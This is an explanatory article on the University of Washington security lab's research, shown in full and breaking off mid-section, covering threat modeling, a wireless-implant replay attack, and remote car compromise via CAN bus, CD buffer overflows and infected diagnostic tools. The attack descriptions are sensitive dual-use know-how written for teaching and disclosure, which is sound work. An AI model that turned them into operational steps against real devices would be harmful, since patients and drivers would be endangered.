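# From car and medical-device hacking to adversarial machine learning at the University of Washington

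## What is the lab, and how does it look for threats?

The Security and Privacy Research Lab is a computer security group in the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering in Seattle. Much of its work consists of attacking products built by others. Lab members obtain a device or program, look for ways an outsider could misuse it, carry out the misuse under controlled conditions and report what they find. With partners elsewhere, they have altered a heart defibrillator by radio, taken control of a car and used stickers to make image-recognition software misread a stop sign. Since 2023 they have also tested AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for a user. The lab also lists among its methods system building, measurement and studies of the people who use a technology.

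Tadayoshi (Yoshi) Kohno joined the university in 2006 and founded the lab. By 2015 he was running it with Franziska Roesner, who had worked on the car experiments as a doctoral student. David Kohlbrenner, whose earlier research exposed flaws in the major web browsers, became a co-director in 2020, as the lab announced in *Welcome, Prof. David Kohlbrenner!*. Kohno left in August 2025 for a chair at Georgetown University, which reported the move in *Trailblazing Computer Scientist and Educator Yoshi Kohno Joins Georgetown*. Students in Seattle still publish with him. The lab's 2026 news page, *Coverage of Yael Eiger's research on carceral technologies*, also lists Nirvan Tyagi among the faculty, and its *People* page lists 13 doctoral students.

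In a 2017 talk, *Experimental Computer Security Research*, Kohno said the group aims to anticipate the risks of future technologies, address them early, and inform policy. In *Benefits and risks of the 'Internet of Things'* (2015), he told the National Science Foundation, which had funded the car work, "We like to look in the places that no one else is looking yet." He added that the lab moves on once other researchers arrive.

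In the same talk, Kohno explains how to choose a target. A good candidate is a technology that matters to many people, changes quickly and could do serious harm if someone subverted it, but whose security is getting no attention from either security researchers or the engineers who build it. The team then either studies one product in depth, which suits an unfamiliar technology, or compares several products in less detail. Kohno does not list evidence that criminals already attack such products as a criterion, and there could hardly be any for a technology that few people own.

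That choice makes success hard to demonstrate. Kohno told Georgetown University that if his research succeeds, the general public will probably never hear about it, because someone will have removed the threat in time. But there would also be no attack if no attacker had ever been interested. Such research therefore needs some other way to show that a threat was worth the effort, and much of the argument over the lab's results has been about what that should be.

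### The security mindset

Every experiment starts with a habit of thought that Kohno and others call the security mindset, which means asking how someone could deliberately make a design fail. The best-known account is *The Security Mindset*, which the security writer Bruce Schneier published in March 2008. One of his examples is an ant farm, a child's toy that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company posted a tube of live ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could travel by mail, while Schneier was interested that the company would send them to anyone whose address you wrote on the card. His other example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought of painting his own on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

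In both stories, the product works as designed. The ants arrive and the liquid identifies its registered owner, but the designers assumed the customer was honest. Schneier argues that good engineers are trained to think about how to make things work, so thinking about how to make them fail doesn't come naturally. He also suspected that teaching someone cryptography or safecracking is far easier than teaching this way of thinking, which is why Kohno's undergraduate course, CSE 484, caught his attention.

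In *How to think like a security professional* (2007), a post on the course blog, Kohno had told his students that most people who see an advertisement for a new product wonder whether they want one. He hoped his students would start wondering how somebody might subvert it. The course required students to post security reviews, though Schneier wrote that it encouraged them to. Under the winter 2008 instructions, on a blog page that opens with *Example Security Review #4*, students had to write a post or a substantial comment every week for ten weeks, including at least two security reviews and two articles on current events. Each review had to summarize a technology, name at least two assets worth protecting, two possible adversaries and two potential weaknesses, and then discuss defenses and assess the risk. The staff reserved the right to remove details of previously unreported flaws from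 students' posts.

The students reviewed pill boxes, traffic lights and dormitory security. One of them had collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name, and asked whether a thief could do the same. Schneier disagreed with minor parts of her analysis but said this hardly mattered because the important thing was that she had noticed the problem. His only evidence that this habit of noticing can be taught is posts like hers, which show that students could do it when their grade depended on it.

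Not everyone accepts that the habit is special to security, or that it is the thing to teach. A reply from the same month, *Security is Mathematics*, holds that universities have trained people to hunt for hidden assumptions for centuries, in courses such as introductory analysis. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modeling, told Dark Reading, in *Let's Play Raising the Stakes for Threat Modeling With Card Games*, that people go wrong when they try to think like an attacker and make the task about mindset when it should be about technique. Kohno's assignment partly meets that objection, because its fixed list of questions is a technique. (The phrase itself has traveled: researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, later took it up.)

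*The Security Cards*, a teaching kit by Denning, Friedman and Kohno (2013), also uses technique to support the mindset. Its 42 cards are divided into four suits, which cover the human impact of an attack and the adversary's motivations, resources and methods. Players in small groups rank the cards by how much each matters to a given system. Cards such as "Religion", "Curiosity or Boredom" and "The Biosphere" make it harder to consider only thieves who want money.

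### A threat model for a front door

The written result of such an exercise is a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. It is paired with a map of the attack surface, all the points where an attacker can send input to the system. Kohno opened his 2009 course, *Computer Security and Privacy*, by distinguishing reliability, which concerns accidental failures, from security, which concerns failures that an intelligent opponent causes on purpose. A fault that would occur by chance once in a million uses may be tolerable in a reliable product, but its rarity offers no protection if someone can trigger it at will.

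A wireless door lock is a good small example. *Smart Locks* (2016), by Ho, Leung and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, examines five locks that a resident opens with a phone.

The analysis starts with the assets, which include the residents and their belongings. Another asset is the lock's log of who came and went, which is private and which the owner may need as evidence. The lock should therefore open only when an authorized person intends it to, and nobody should be able to stop it from logging an entry.

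The next step is to list the attackers and what each of them can do. Ho and colleagues consider a stranger who can watch the door and touch the lock but has no key, and a thief who has stolen the owner's phone. They also consider a former tenant or babysitter whose phone still holds a digital key after the owner cancels it, and two accomplices, one near the owner and one near the door, who use radio equipment to relay signals between the phone and the lock. They left out lock picking because a conventional deadbolt has the same problem. Other lists are longer, such as the one in *Towards a Secure IoT*, a paper on connected household devices by Camp, Henry, Kohno and others. It adds guests, app developers, the manufacturer and foreign governments, and points out that a nosy neighbor is much easier to keep out than a government.

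The entry points include the lock's Bluetooth radio, the owner's phone app and the maker's servers. One model, the Kevo, also has a touch sensor on the outside of the door. Some entry points appear only when a household combines devices. Camp and colleagues describe a lock that opens on a spoken command. If the voice assistant sits near the entrance, a person outside can unlock the door by saying the words, even though neither product is defective on its own.

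The list makes the weaknesses easier to find. Four of the five locks had no direct internet connection and relied on users' phones to carry messages from the maker's server. When the owner of a Danalock, one of these four, canceled someone's key, the server sent the cancellation to that person's phone. The person could switch the phone to airplane mode and keep opening the door. No record reached the log, and the owner's app still reported that the cancellation had worked.

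A stranger without a key could sometimes get in too. The August lock opened automatically when the owner's phone came home. The researchers mounted one on a back door and walked in through the front, and the back door unlocked in all ten trials. The Kevo lock was meant to open at a touch only if an authorized phone was outside. On an ordinary apartment door, it stayed locked in all 60 attempts with the phone indoors. But in a home where one room juts out past the front door, the lock detected a phone in that room as being outside and opened in all ten trials. The team didn't have the hardware to try the attack with radio equipment, so it remained a prediction based on earlier research on cars.

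The harms are theft, intrusion and possibly meeting the intruder face to face. In *Computer Security and the Modern Home*, Denning, Kohno and Levy (2013) assess a risk by the feasibility of the attack, the attractiveness of the target and the damage that would follow. The airplane-mode trick is highly feasible because it takes no skill. But the attacker must once have held a key and must come to the door in person, so one person cannot use it to rob a thousand homes.

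The remedy depends on which attacker the designer worries about most. The fifth lock, Lockitron, had a permanent internet connection, and its server checked every request, so a canceled key stopped working at once. But that connection also exposes the lock to remote attacks and can lock residents out when the server is down. Ho and colleagues preferred a compromise in which every honest user's phone brings the lock an up-to-date list of keys. The former babysitter then keeps access only until someone else in the household next uses the door.

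### Telling the maker

Under responsible disclosure, someone who finds such a flaw reports it privately to the maker and allows time for a repair before publishing. Publishing early helps attackers as well as owners, but never publishing leaves owners exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The Berkeley team contacted all the lock makers.

Finding the right person to contact was sometimes the hard part for the lab. When the lab and its partners at the University of California, San Diego finished their car experiments, Karl Koscher, the lead doctoral student in Seattle, did not know whom to contact at the manufacturer, or whether there was anyone to contact. The researchers did reach the company, General Motors, but left its name out of their paper. Kohno told the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab that the weaknesses came from the way the whole industry built cars, so naming one company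 would have misled readers.

Disclosure also covers what the public hears. In his talk on method, Kohno said research on medical implants could end badly if the press frightened patients away from life-saving devices, or if the industry and its regulator ignored the findings. The defibrillator team therefore approached respected news outlets before publication and undersold the story, avoiding words such as "hacker" and stressing that the current risk to patients was low.

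### When the target is a machine learning model

Locks and cars run on rules that programmers wrote, whereas a machine learning model is a program that gets its behavior from examples. A classifier, for instance, is a model that gives one label to a whole image. After training on many labeled photographs, it can label new ones. Such models have weak points that no programmer put there, and the lab's later work deals with these.

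An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err, such as a stop sign with marks chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. If fog causes the same error, it is an ordinary mistake, because nobody designed the input. The attacker may accept any wrong label or may want a particular one, such as a speed limit. Good scores on ordinary photographs offer little protection, because the attacker can search for an unusual input on which the model fails.

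The change an attacker makes is called a perturbation. In a digital image, it can be a slight adjustment to many pixels, too faint for a person to notice. On a physical object, it might be a pattern of stickers or paint, which has to keep working as the camera moves and the light changes. Attackers normally limit the perturbation in some way. Covering a whole road sign with a sheet would defeat a classifier, but it would reveal nothing about the model, and drivers would notice it.

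Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including the numerical settings that training produced, and uses them to calculate which changes to the input will push the output toward an error. A black-box attacker works without that knowledge and may submit inputs and study the answers, or build the attack on a different model and try it on the real one. Success across models is called transfer. A white-box result can show that a weakness exists, but it does not necessarily show that an outsider could exploit it in a product whose maker keeps the model secret. If the maker publishes the model's files, any attacker can use white-box methods.

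## How did researchers alter a heart defibrillator by radio?

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator is a battery-powered device about the size of a pager. A surgeon places it under the skin below the collarbone and runs wires to the heart. If the heart slows, the device sends small pulses to keep it beating, as a pacemaker does. If the heart beats dangerously fast, the device delivers a large shock to restore a normal rhythm. Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008) report in *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* that a pacing pulse carries about 25 millionths of a joule and a shock carries 14 to 40 joules, so a single shock can shorten the battery's life by weeks. Most batteries last five to seven years, and very few are rechargeable. Replacing a device requires surgery, which can lead to serious infection or death.

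The radio lets a clinic adjust the device without operating on the patient. Staff use an external console, called a programmer, to read the implant's records, change its settings or switch it off before surgery. Older models communicated near 175 kHz over about 8 centimeters. Newer ones used the 402 to 405 MHz band, with a specified range of two to five meters. At that distance, the console can stay outside the sterile area of an operating room, and a monitor in the patient's home can collect data overnight and send it to the doctor.

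Later in 2008 the same group published an attack on a real device in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008). They knew of no earlier rigorous public study of how a commercial implant behaved under attack. The student leaders were Daniel Halperin, a doctoral student in Seattle, and Thomas Heydt-Benjamin and Benjamin Ransford, both at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The senior members were Kohno, Kevin Fu of UMass Amherst, and William Maisel, a cardiologist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School. The team studied one model, the Medtronic Maximo DR, which had been on the US market since 2003 and used the older 175 kHz band.

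The researchers considered three kinds of attacker. The first has a commercial programmer, perhaps stolen from a clinic. The programmers the team tried had no technical controls limiting their use to authorized staff. The second only eavesdrops on the radio traffic between an implant and a programmer. The third can also transmit, using equipment that need not follow the maker's protocol or the legal limits on radio power.

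### Decoding the signals

The researchers first had to work out what the two devices were sending. An oscilloscope, which records electrical signals, picked up the transmissions easily, but its memory held only about eight seconds, less than a whole session. So they added a software radio, a general-purpose radio that uses a program on an ordinary computer to process signals.

The programmer's signal was easier to decode than the defibrillator's. A cable between the programmer's main unit and the part that staff hold over the patient's chest carried the raw bits, so the team could tap the cable and compare those bits with the radio signal. The team found that the programmer switched between 150 and 200 kHz to represent its two symbols.

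The implant had no such cable to tap, so the researchers used the programmer to set the patient's name to a string of As and then searched the implant's transmissions for the repeated letter. They found that the implant stays on one frequency and encodes its data by shifting the radio wave by half a cycle.

Neither device encrypted what it sent. An eavesdropper could read the patient's name, date of birth, medical ID number and history, and the doctor's name and phone number. (The team had stored invented data on the implant.) An eavesdropper could also pick up heart readings, which the implant began sending 32 times a second when a strong magnet came within 5 centimeters. To confirm what these readings were, the researchers fed the implant an artificial electrical signal in place of a heartbeat and changed its rhythm, and the transmitted data changed to match.

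All this worked from several centimeters away without an amplifier. The best antennas came from a pacemaker removed from a patient and from another Medtronic product, but a hand-wound antenna also worked.

### Replaying the commands

The team used replay attacks, which worked without fully decoding the protocol. In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine command and transmits it again later. The implant could not tell the copy from the original. The researchers switched off the programmer, replayed a recording in a loop, often for several minutes, and then checked the implant's state. Because they did not time their transmissions to fit the implant's replies, many attempts failed, and they could not always count the successes.

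| Recorded command | Replays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request for identification | Several, all successful | The implant sent its model and serial number |
| Request for stored data | Number not given | The implant sent the patient's name, diagnosis and other details |
| Change of patient name | About 10 on average | The implant stored the new name |
| Change of clock | About 10 on average | The implant's date or time changed |
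| Switching off therapies | 24 | The implant would no longer respond to dangerous heart rhythms |
| Test shock | 30, at least 3 successful | The implant gave a shock with an average peak of 137.7 volts |

Doctors use the test shock during implantation to deliberately set off ventricular fibrillation, a potentially lethal rhythm, and see whether the new device stops it. In the lab, the researchers used a resistor in place of the heart. The programmer's own command produced an average peak of 138.4 volts across the resistor, and the replayed command produced almost the same voltage.

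The replay also worked after the team turned off every automatic therapy. In a patient, the implant could then have started a fibrillation that it would not treat. The programmer's software makes it difficult for a doctor to do this by accident, but a software radio bypasses the programmer, and the implant made no check of its own. Halperin and colleagues concluded that makers should not rely on outside equipment to enforce safety rules. If a procedure exists only to test a function, the implant itself should block the procedure while that function is off.

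They also suspected that an attacker could drain the battery by keeping the implant transmitting, but they did not measure how much power this would use.

The active attacks worked across several centimeters of air with a simple amplifier, and selected attacks worked within one centimeter without it. The researchers did not try to extend the range, so these distances may not be the maximum. They also replayed each recording only to the implant it came from. To use this method on a patient, an attacker would first have to record a suitable session with that patient's device or do more reverse engineering, neither of which would be necessary with a stolen programmer.

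The paper left out details that would help someone repeat the attacks. It also described no scenarios in which an attacker harms a patient, a departure from normal practice in security research.

### Defenses that use no battery power

An implant could guard against such attacks by checking who is contacting it, but each check uses energy, so an attacker could drain the battery by sending repeated false requests. The team therefore proposed three "zero-power" defenses, which draw their energy from the radio signal of whoever is contacting the implant.

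The prototype, called WISPer, was a circuit the size of a postage stamp with a small processor and a buzzer. A commercial tag reader transmitting at 915 MHz powered it. The defibrillator used a much lower frequency, 175 kHz, but the researchers thought similar hardware might work at that frequency.

The simplest defense is to notify the patient. When a radio contacts the device, the incoming energy powers a buzzer. To imitate implantation, the team put WISPer under 1 centimeter of bacon, with 4 centimeters of ground beef beneath it. The buzzer measured 84 decibels at the surface of the meat, and the researchers could easily hear it from a meter away. In open air, it reached 67 decibels at a meter, somewhat louder than normal conversation. The buzzer does not stop an attack, and a patient who has poor hearing or is in a noisy place might miss it. The team noted that the same part can vibrate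 instead.

Authentication goes further by making the programmer prove that it is genuine. In the proposed scheme, every commercial programmer holds a master key, K<sub>M</sub>, in secure hardware. Each implant has an identity number, I, and its own secret key, K, which the maker derives from the other two values with a cryptographic function: K = f(K<sub>M</sub>, I). The exchange then runs as follows:

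1. The programmer asks for access.
2. The implant replies with I and a number, N, that should be unpredictable and different each time.
3. The programmer calculates K from K<sub>M</sub> and I, encrypts N with it, and sends back the result.
4. The implant does the same encryption and grants access only if the two results match.

An eavesdropper who records one exchange cannot replay it successfully, because the next one will use a different N. The prototype ran the encryption and comparison reliably on harvested power, which showed that the calculation needs no battery. However, it used a fixed N that the programmer knew in advance, so the protection against replay was not tested.

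The scheme would require hospitals, clinics and ambulances to have programmers containing the master key, and anyone who extracted the key from one of them could pose as a programmer to every implant. Halperin and colleagues offered no way to cancel a stolen key and called key management an open problem.

Their third proposal is a key exchange that the patient can feel and that needs no permanent shared secret. The programmer's radio signal powers the implant's circuit, which generates a random key and sends it out as sound. A microphone pressed against the skin picks up the key, and the two devices can then use it to protect their radio traffic. The prototype sent a 128-bit key in 0.4 seconds. The sound measured 75 decibels through a human hand, but fell below the meter's 60-decibel minimum when the microphone was off the skin. This suggests eavesdropping would be difficult but doesn't prove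 it, since an attacker could use a better microphone or pick up stray electrical signals from the circuit.

The team did not build any of these defenses into a real implant, and it presented them as a starting point for manufacturers and other researchers.

### When the stranger is a doctor

Restricting access to an implant can be dangerous. In their companion article, Halperin and colleagues imagined an unconscious patient who arrives alone at an emergency room, perhaps in a foreign country. If access is unrestricted, the staff can use standard equipment to identify the implant, read the patient's recent heart data and change the settings. They can do none of this if the device gives access only to people the patient has approved. They may not even be able to switch off a defibrillator before surgery, when an unexpected shock could injure the surgeon.

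Every compromise between security and emergency access has a drawback. A back door for emergency rooms would also admit attackers who discovered it. The manufacturer could approve access over the internet, but the connection might fail during an emergency. A password on a bracelet would be useless if the patient had left the bracelet at home. Engineers at Rice University later proposed using the heartbeat itself. As Inside Science reported, a programming device touching the patient would read the heart's signal, and access would depend on a match with the implant's own reading. Requiring touch would let an emergency doctor in but keep out an attacker across the room.

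Patients must also be willing to live with whatever security system designers choose. Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, interviewed people with cardiac implants at the Beth Israel Deaconess clinic in Boston and reported results for 13 of them, aged 41 to 80. Each patient saw mockups of eight security systems, and eleven gave usable answers about which ones they liked and disliked.

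- **Touch-based access:** a device that staff place against the body to gain access. Three patients liked it and nobody disliked it.
- **Plain wristband:** a band that blocks strangers while the patient wears it and leaves the implant open when someone takes it off. Nobody liked it and four disliked it.
- **Wristband with safety features:** the same band, with a warning about strong magnets and an automatic emergency call. Five liked it and three disliked it.
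- **Visible tattoo:** a password in the form of a barcode on the skin. One liked it and six disliked it.
- **Ultraviolet tattoo:** a barcode visible only under special light. Two liked it and three disliked it.
- **Automatic emergency mode:** an implant that opens access when it detects an emergency. Three liked it and two disliked it.

None of the patients liked the password on a medical bracelet or the wristband with extras of their choice, such as a watch. Their reasons often had little to do with security. One patient said wearing a bracelet would make them feel like an invalid. Security researchers had repeatedly suggested tattoos to the team as a solution, but the same patient, who was Jewish, associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps.

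Of the 12 patients who gave a usable answer, 10 said they were not concerned about someone changing their implant's settings without permission. One said, "Anybody that wants to get to me that bad, be my guest." Yet seven of nine agreed that future implants should have some protection. The sample came from a single clinic and was too small to determine which system manufacturers should build, but no single design pleased everyone. Even the best combination of three left two of the 11 patients without a system they liked.

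Medical staff put more weight on access. Denning's doctoral thesis, *Human-Centric Security and Privacy for Emerging Technologies* (2014), describes workshops with 24 people, most of them doctors and nurses. The wristband with safety features was the most popular design, liked by 58%, partly because anyone can open access by removing it. But a patient who isn't wearing it has no protection. Half recommended against the ultraviolet tattoo. The participants were also more skeptical than the patients about the implant that detects emergencies, and one pointed out that existing devices cannot recognize some abnormal heart rhythms correctly.

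### Was the danger real?

The immediate objection was that the attack was impractical. Popular Science's *Could Your Pacemaker be Hacked?* (2008) reported that the hardware had cost more than $30,000 and had to be within inches of the device. The cost is a weaker objection than it sounds, because the University of Washington described the software radio as inexpensive and much of the other equipment was used to work out the protocol. An attacker would not need to repeat that work if someone else published the protocol.

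Fu conceded to SC Magazine, in *Pacemakers vulnerable to attack*, that the work had taken a fairly skilled team and had succeeded only at close range in a laboratory. Kohno said in the university's announcement that patients should not be concerned and that the team knew of no patient harmed by a malicious attack. Gadi Evron, an outside specialist who had spoken about hacking implants the year before, told Scientific American, in *Heart-Stopper*, that such attacks were unlikely for the time being, but that the medical industry should prepare before it faced them in 10 or 15 years.

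Medtronic's spokesman told SC Magazine that the industry had taken strong measures against remote tampering, but the safeguards he mentioned protected devices from "normal daily interference". Such interference is very unlikely to form a valid command, whereas an attacker can record one.

The researchers based their case on where the technology was heading. Manufacturers were already selling implants with a range measured in meters, and according to the companion article, an attacker might extend this with a directional antenna and a cheap amplifier. Denning and colleagues added evidence about motive: in November 2007 and March 2008, attackers had posted flashing images on support websites for people with epilepsy, causing some of them pain and seizures. These attacks showed that some people will use technology to hurt patients they have never met, although no implants were involved.

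Later research supported the prediction about range. Denning reports that Gollakota and colleagues later compromised a cardiac implant that communicates over meters. Archer News reported that researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium found at least ten types of defibrillator vulnerable. One of the researchers, Dave Singelée, said an attacker would need only basic knowledge of electronics and telecommunications. These results counter the objection that the weakness mattered only at a few centimeters, but they do not show that anyone has attacked a patient this way.

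### What regulators did

The lab announced in *Pacemaker and Implantable Defibrillator Security Paper at Oakland* (2008) that the study had won the Best Paper Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in the field. The study also influenced other researchers. Denning and colleagues cited it as a reason for their interviews, and Denning's thesis describes a series of later proposals for protecting implants.

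Its influence on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, is harder to establish. The agency knew about the problem before the attack became public. In August 2007 an FDA official, Paul Jones, told Halperin and colleagues that medical device security was "in its infancy" and that connecting devices to networks created new challenges. The team also had a direct link to the agency through Maisel, who was an FDA consultant and had chaired one of its advisory panels, but that link doesn't show that the findings changed a rule.

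The FDA was slow to take formal action. It issued guidance in 2014 on the security information that manufacturers should provide before selling a device, and in 2016 on handling flaws in devices already in use. Such guidance is not binding on manufacturers. The car industry responded faster to the lab's next major study.

Other attacks also put pressure on manufacturers. In *Hack Attacks* (2012), Medtronic told the American College of Cardiology that it was increasing its efforts to prevent tampering and welcomed information from security researchers. Its tone had changed markedly since 2008, but it was responding to an attack on one of its insulin pumps, not on the defibrillator.

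In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical, in the United States. Clinic staff could update the firmware, the software built into the device, without surgery, so that the pacemaker would check the authorization of equipment trying to communicate with it. Halperin and colleagues had proposed a check with the same purpose nine years earlier. However, a security company called MedSec found the flaws that led to the recall, and there is no clear connection between the 2008 experiments and the update.

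Congress then turned part of the FDA's advice into law. In December 2022, it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (Morgan Lewis, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025). The section took effect in March 2023 and covers "cyber devices", broadly those that contain software and can connect to the internet. A manufacturer seeking to sell one must have a plan for dealing with security flaws and supply a list of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure" (quoted in Hogan Lovells, *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance*).

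The FDA issued new guidance in September 2023 and explained the statutory duties in an update, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025). The current version, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), replaced it on February 3, 2026, the day after a new regulation on manufacturers' quality systems took effect. The guidance recommends threat modeling and security testing, and its suggested controls include authentication and cryptography, both of which the 2003 defibrillator lacked. But the agency mandates no specific technical measures, as Bloomberg Government notes in *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, and leaves the choice of methods to the manufacturer.

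The background section of the 2026 guidance explains its concern by citing WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers at hospitals around the world, and a 2020 attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere, as well as flaws in software components that many devices share. That section does not mention the 2008 study or any attack on an individual patient's implant. The incidents it lists disrupted whole hospitals or exposed many products at once, whereas the defibrillator attack required someone to get within centimeters of one person.

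## How did researchers take control of a car?

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units, or ECUs. One runs the engine, another runs the brakes, and others operate the airbags, lights, locks and radio. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab cites an estimate that the average luxury sedan around 2010 had as many as 70 ECUs running more than 150 megabytes of code.

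Car makers introduced the first of these computers to meet strict limits on exhaust emissions, as Foster and Koscher explain in *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (2015). Later ECUs needed information from one another. A car changes gear more smoothly if the transmission's ECU can signal the engine's ECU to reduce torque briefly. After a crash, a signal from the airbag unit can shut off the fuel pump. A separate wire between every pair of units would be heavy and expensive, so makers put the units on a shared network. This is usually the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, which the German supplier Bosch began developing in 1983. In one car that Koscher studied, even the radio was linked to other units. It received the car's speed so that it could adjust its volume, and it also produced the clicking sound of the turn signals.

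A message on the bus, called a frame, consists mainly of an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum for detecting accidental errors. The identifier normally indicates the type of message, such as a speed reading. Every unit on the bus receives every frame and uses the ones it needs. If two units start transmitting at the same time, the frame with the lower identifier gets through undamaged. The units send the identifier one bit at a time, and a 0 on the wire overrides a 1, so a unit that sends a 1 but detects a 0 stops and waits.

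This works well against electrical noise and heavy traffic. It does not protect against a unit that an attacker controls, because any unit can send any frame and the receivers cannot check where it came from. An attacker who has taken over the radio can send a false speed in frames with the identifier that the brake unit uses for speed readings. The checksum will be correct, and the speedometer will display the false speed.

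Mechanics' tools use the same network. US law has required cars to have a standard diagnostic socket, the OBD-II port, since 1996, and has required it to work over CAN since 2008. Many ECUs accept diagnostic commands to read their memory, replace their software or operate a part directly. Before accepting a sensitive command, an ECU is supposed to send a challenge that only an authorized tool can answer. Foster and Koscher write that these checks are often weak. Some makers used keys so short that an attacker could try them all, and others used a very simple calculation to combine the challenge with a known secret.

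### The 2010 experiments

After the defibrillator study, Kohno and Stefan Savage, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, chose the computerized car as their next target. The team bought two 2009 Chevrolet Impalas, one for each university. Savage told the lab that they gave the students the keys and said to "go figure it out". Stephen Checkoway led the doctoral students in San Diego, and Koscher led those in Seattle. Alexei Czeskis, Franziska Roesner and Shwetak Patel also worked on the project at Washington, while Damon McCoy, Danny Anderson, Hovav Shacham and Brian Kantor worked on it at San Diego. The team published its first results in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010).

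The team wrote a program called CarShark, which recorded the traffic on the bus and could add its own frames. Learning what the frames meant was harder, since car makers rarely publish this. Every unit on the bus receives every frame, so a researcher can press a button, note which frame appears and send it again to see whether it has the same effect.

Some effects, such as disabling the brakes, have no ordinary frame because no ECU needs to send such a command in normal operation. For these, the researchers used diagnostic commands, and found that they could discover almost everything a unit could do by sending it random data. According to UC San Diego, random messages put the brake controller into a test mode in which the team could release the pressure in the brake system.

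The researchers studied some units on a laboratory bench. They also drove the car to the computer science building, raised it on jack stands, and repeatedly revved the engine and sounded the horn while students walked past. Roesner recalls that they once accidentally left the horn stuck on, as White reports in *Allen School and UCSD teams earn Test of Time award*. They ran the moving tests on a decommissioned airstrip. Czeskis, who rode motorcycles and owned protective gear, drove after signing a waiver that mentioned the possibility of death.

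With the car stationary, the team could make the radio click and chime, write its own message on the instrument panel, and falsify the fuel gauge and speedometer. In one version the speedometer showed 100 mph minus the true speed, so a driver doing 70 would have seen 30. Other commands locked and unlocked the doors, turned off the lights, ran the wipers and sounded the horn. The lab reports that these commands also worked at 40 mph.

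Control of the engine and brakes was more dangerous. The researchers could briefly raise the engine's speed or shut the engine off. They could also lock one or several brakes, or release the brakes and stop the driver from applying them.

The Impala had more than one CAN bus, which might have limited the damage. People in the industry later told the researchers that makers usually separate buses for bandwidth and ease of integration. The researchers had at first assumed that the reason was security, with critical parts such as the engine on one bus and less important parts on another. The car needed a few units that connected to both buses, including the telematics unit, which calls for help after a crash and which General Motors sells as OnStar. An attacker on either bus could replace the software in such a unit and make it send frames to the other bus, so control of almost any ECU led to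 control of the whole car.

### Why not just cut the brake lines?

These attacks all required a connection to the car's internal network. Critics replied that an attacker was unlikely to get one, and that anyone who did could simply cut the brake lines. In the opening paragraphs of the team's next paper, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues described this criticism of their threat model as "significant, and justifiable".

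The researchers could have defended the first study a little more, because a cut brake line remains visible after a crash, whereas they had shown that they could plant malicious code in the telematics unit and then wipe it. But someone would still have had to get into each car. The 2010 experiments showed what an attacker could do from inside the car's network, but not how they would get there.

To answer that, Checkoway and colleagues separated two things that a threat model can easily run together. One is technical ability, meaning what the attacker can learn and build. They assumed an attacker who could obtain a car of the same model, take it apart and write working attacks for it, as they had done themselves. The other is what the attacker must do in the field to deliver the attack to somebody else's car. They sorted the car's entry points by this second requirement:

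- **Indirect physical access:** the attacker never touches the car, but something that does touch it carries the attack in. Examples are a CD, a music player and a mechanic's diagnostic tool.
- **Short-range wireless access:** the attacker places a transmitter between 5 and 300 meters from the car, depending on the channel. Bluetooth, remote keys and tire-pressure sensors belong here.
- **Long-range wireless access:** the attacker can be more than a kilometer away. Some of these channels, such as satellite radio, broadcast to every car that tunes in, while a cellular link reaches one particular car.

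The team then looked for working attacks in each category. They copied the software out of the ECUs, usually over the CAN bus, and searched it for mistakes. Because failed attempts tended to permanently disable a unit, they also bought spares online. They counted an attack as a success only if it gave them complete control of the car's systems.

| Route | What the attacker must do | What the user would notice | Likely reach |
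|---|---|---|---|
| CD with a software update | Get the disc into the car | A cryptic message on the display | One car per disc |
| CD with an altered song | Get the driver to play the song | A CD that seems faulty | Moderate |
| Diagnostic tool | Get onto a repair shop's network | Nothing | Every car the tool serves, and other tools |
| Bluetooth, through a phone | Put a malicious app on the driver's phone | Nothing | Large |
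| Bluetooth, directly | Stay near the running car, often for hours | Nothing | Small |
| Cellular link | Phone the car | Nothing | Large |

### Through the CD player and the repair shop

The media player came from an outside supplier and had an update feature that the manufacturer did not use and seems not to have known about. If a disc held a file with a particular name, the player showed an obscure message and replaced its own software unless the user pressed the right button.

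The altered song exploited a buffer overflow, a very common kind of flaw. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data. If it does not check the data's length, a longer input spills into neighboring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra data carefully can make the program run the attacker's instructions. The team found such a flaw in the way the player read WMA audio files. They made a song that played perfectly on a computer but sent frames they had chosen when played in the car. A driver might download such a file from a file-sharing network.

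The diagnostic tool connected a repair shop's computer to a car's OBD-II port. The manufacturer recommended using it over Wi-Fi. The tool accepted connections from anyone on the shop's network without checking their identity, and another flaw let the researchers run their own programs on it. They wrote one that infected the tool, which then planted code in the telematics unit of any car a mechanic connected to it. The code could lie dormant until a set date and time. The researchers also made a version that searched for other diagnostic tools within range and copied itself to them.

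This attack is the most direct answer to the objection that attackers need physical access to the car, because an honest mechanic connects a device to the car's internal network during routine maintenance.

### Through Bluetooth

The car used Bluetooth for hands-free calls. The researchers counted more than 20 places where its Bluetooth program used a copying function that does not check the length of its input. They examined the first closely and found they could exploit it. An attacker would need a device that the car accepts as paired, and the team tried two ways of getting one.

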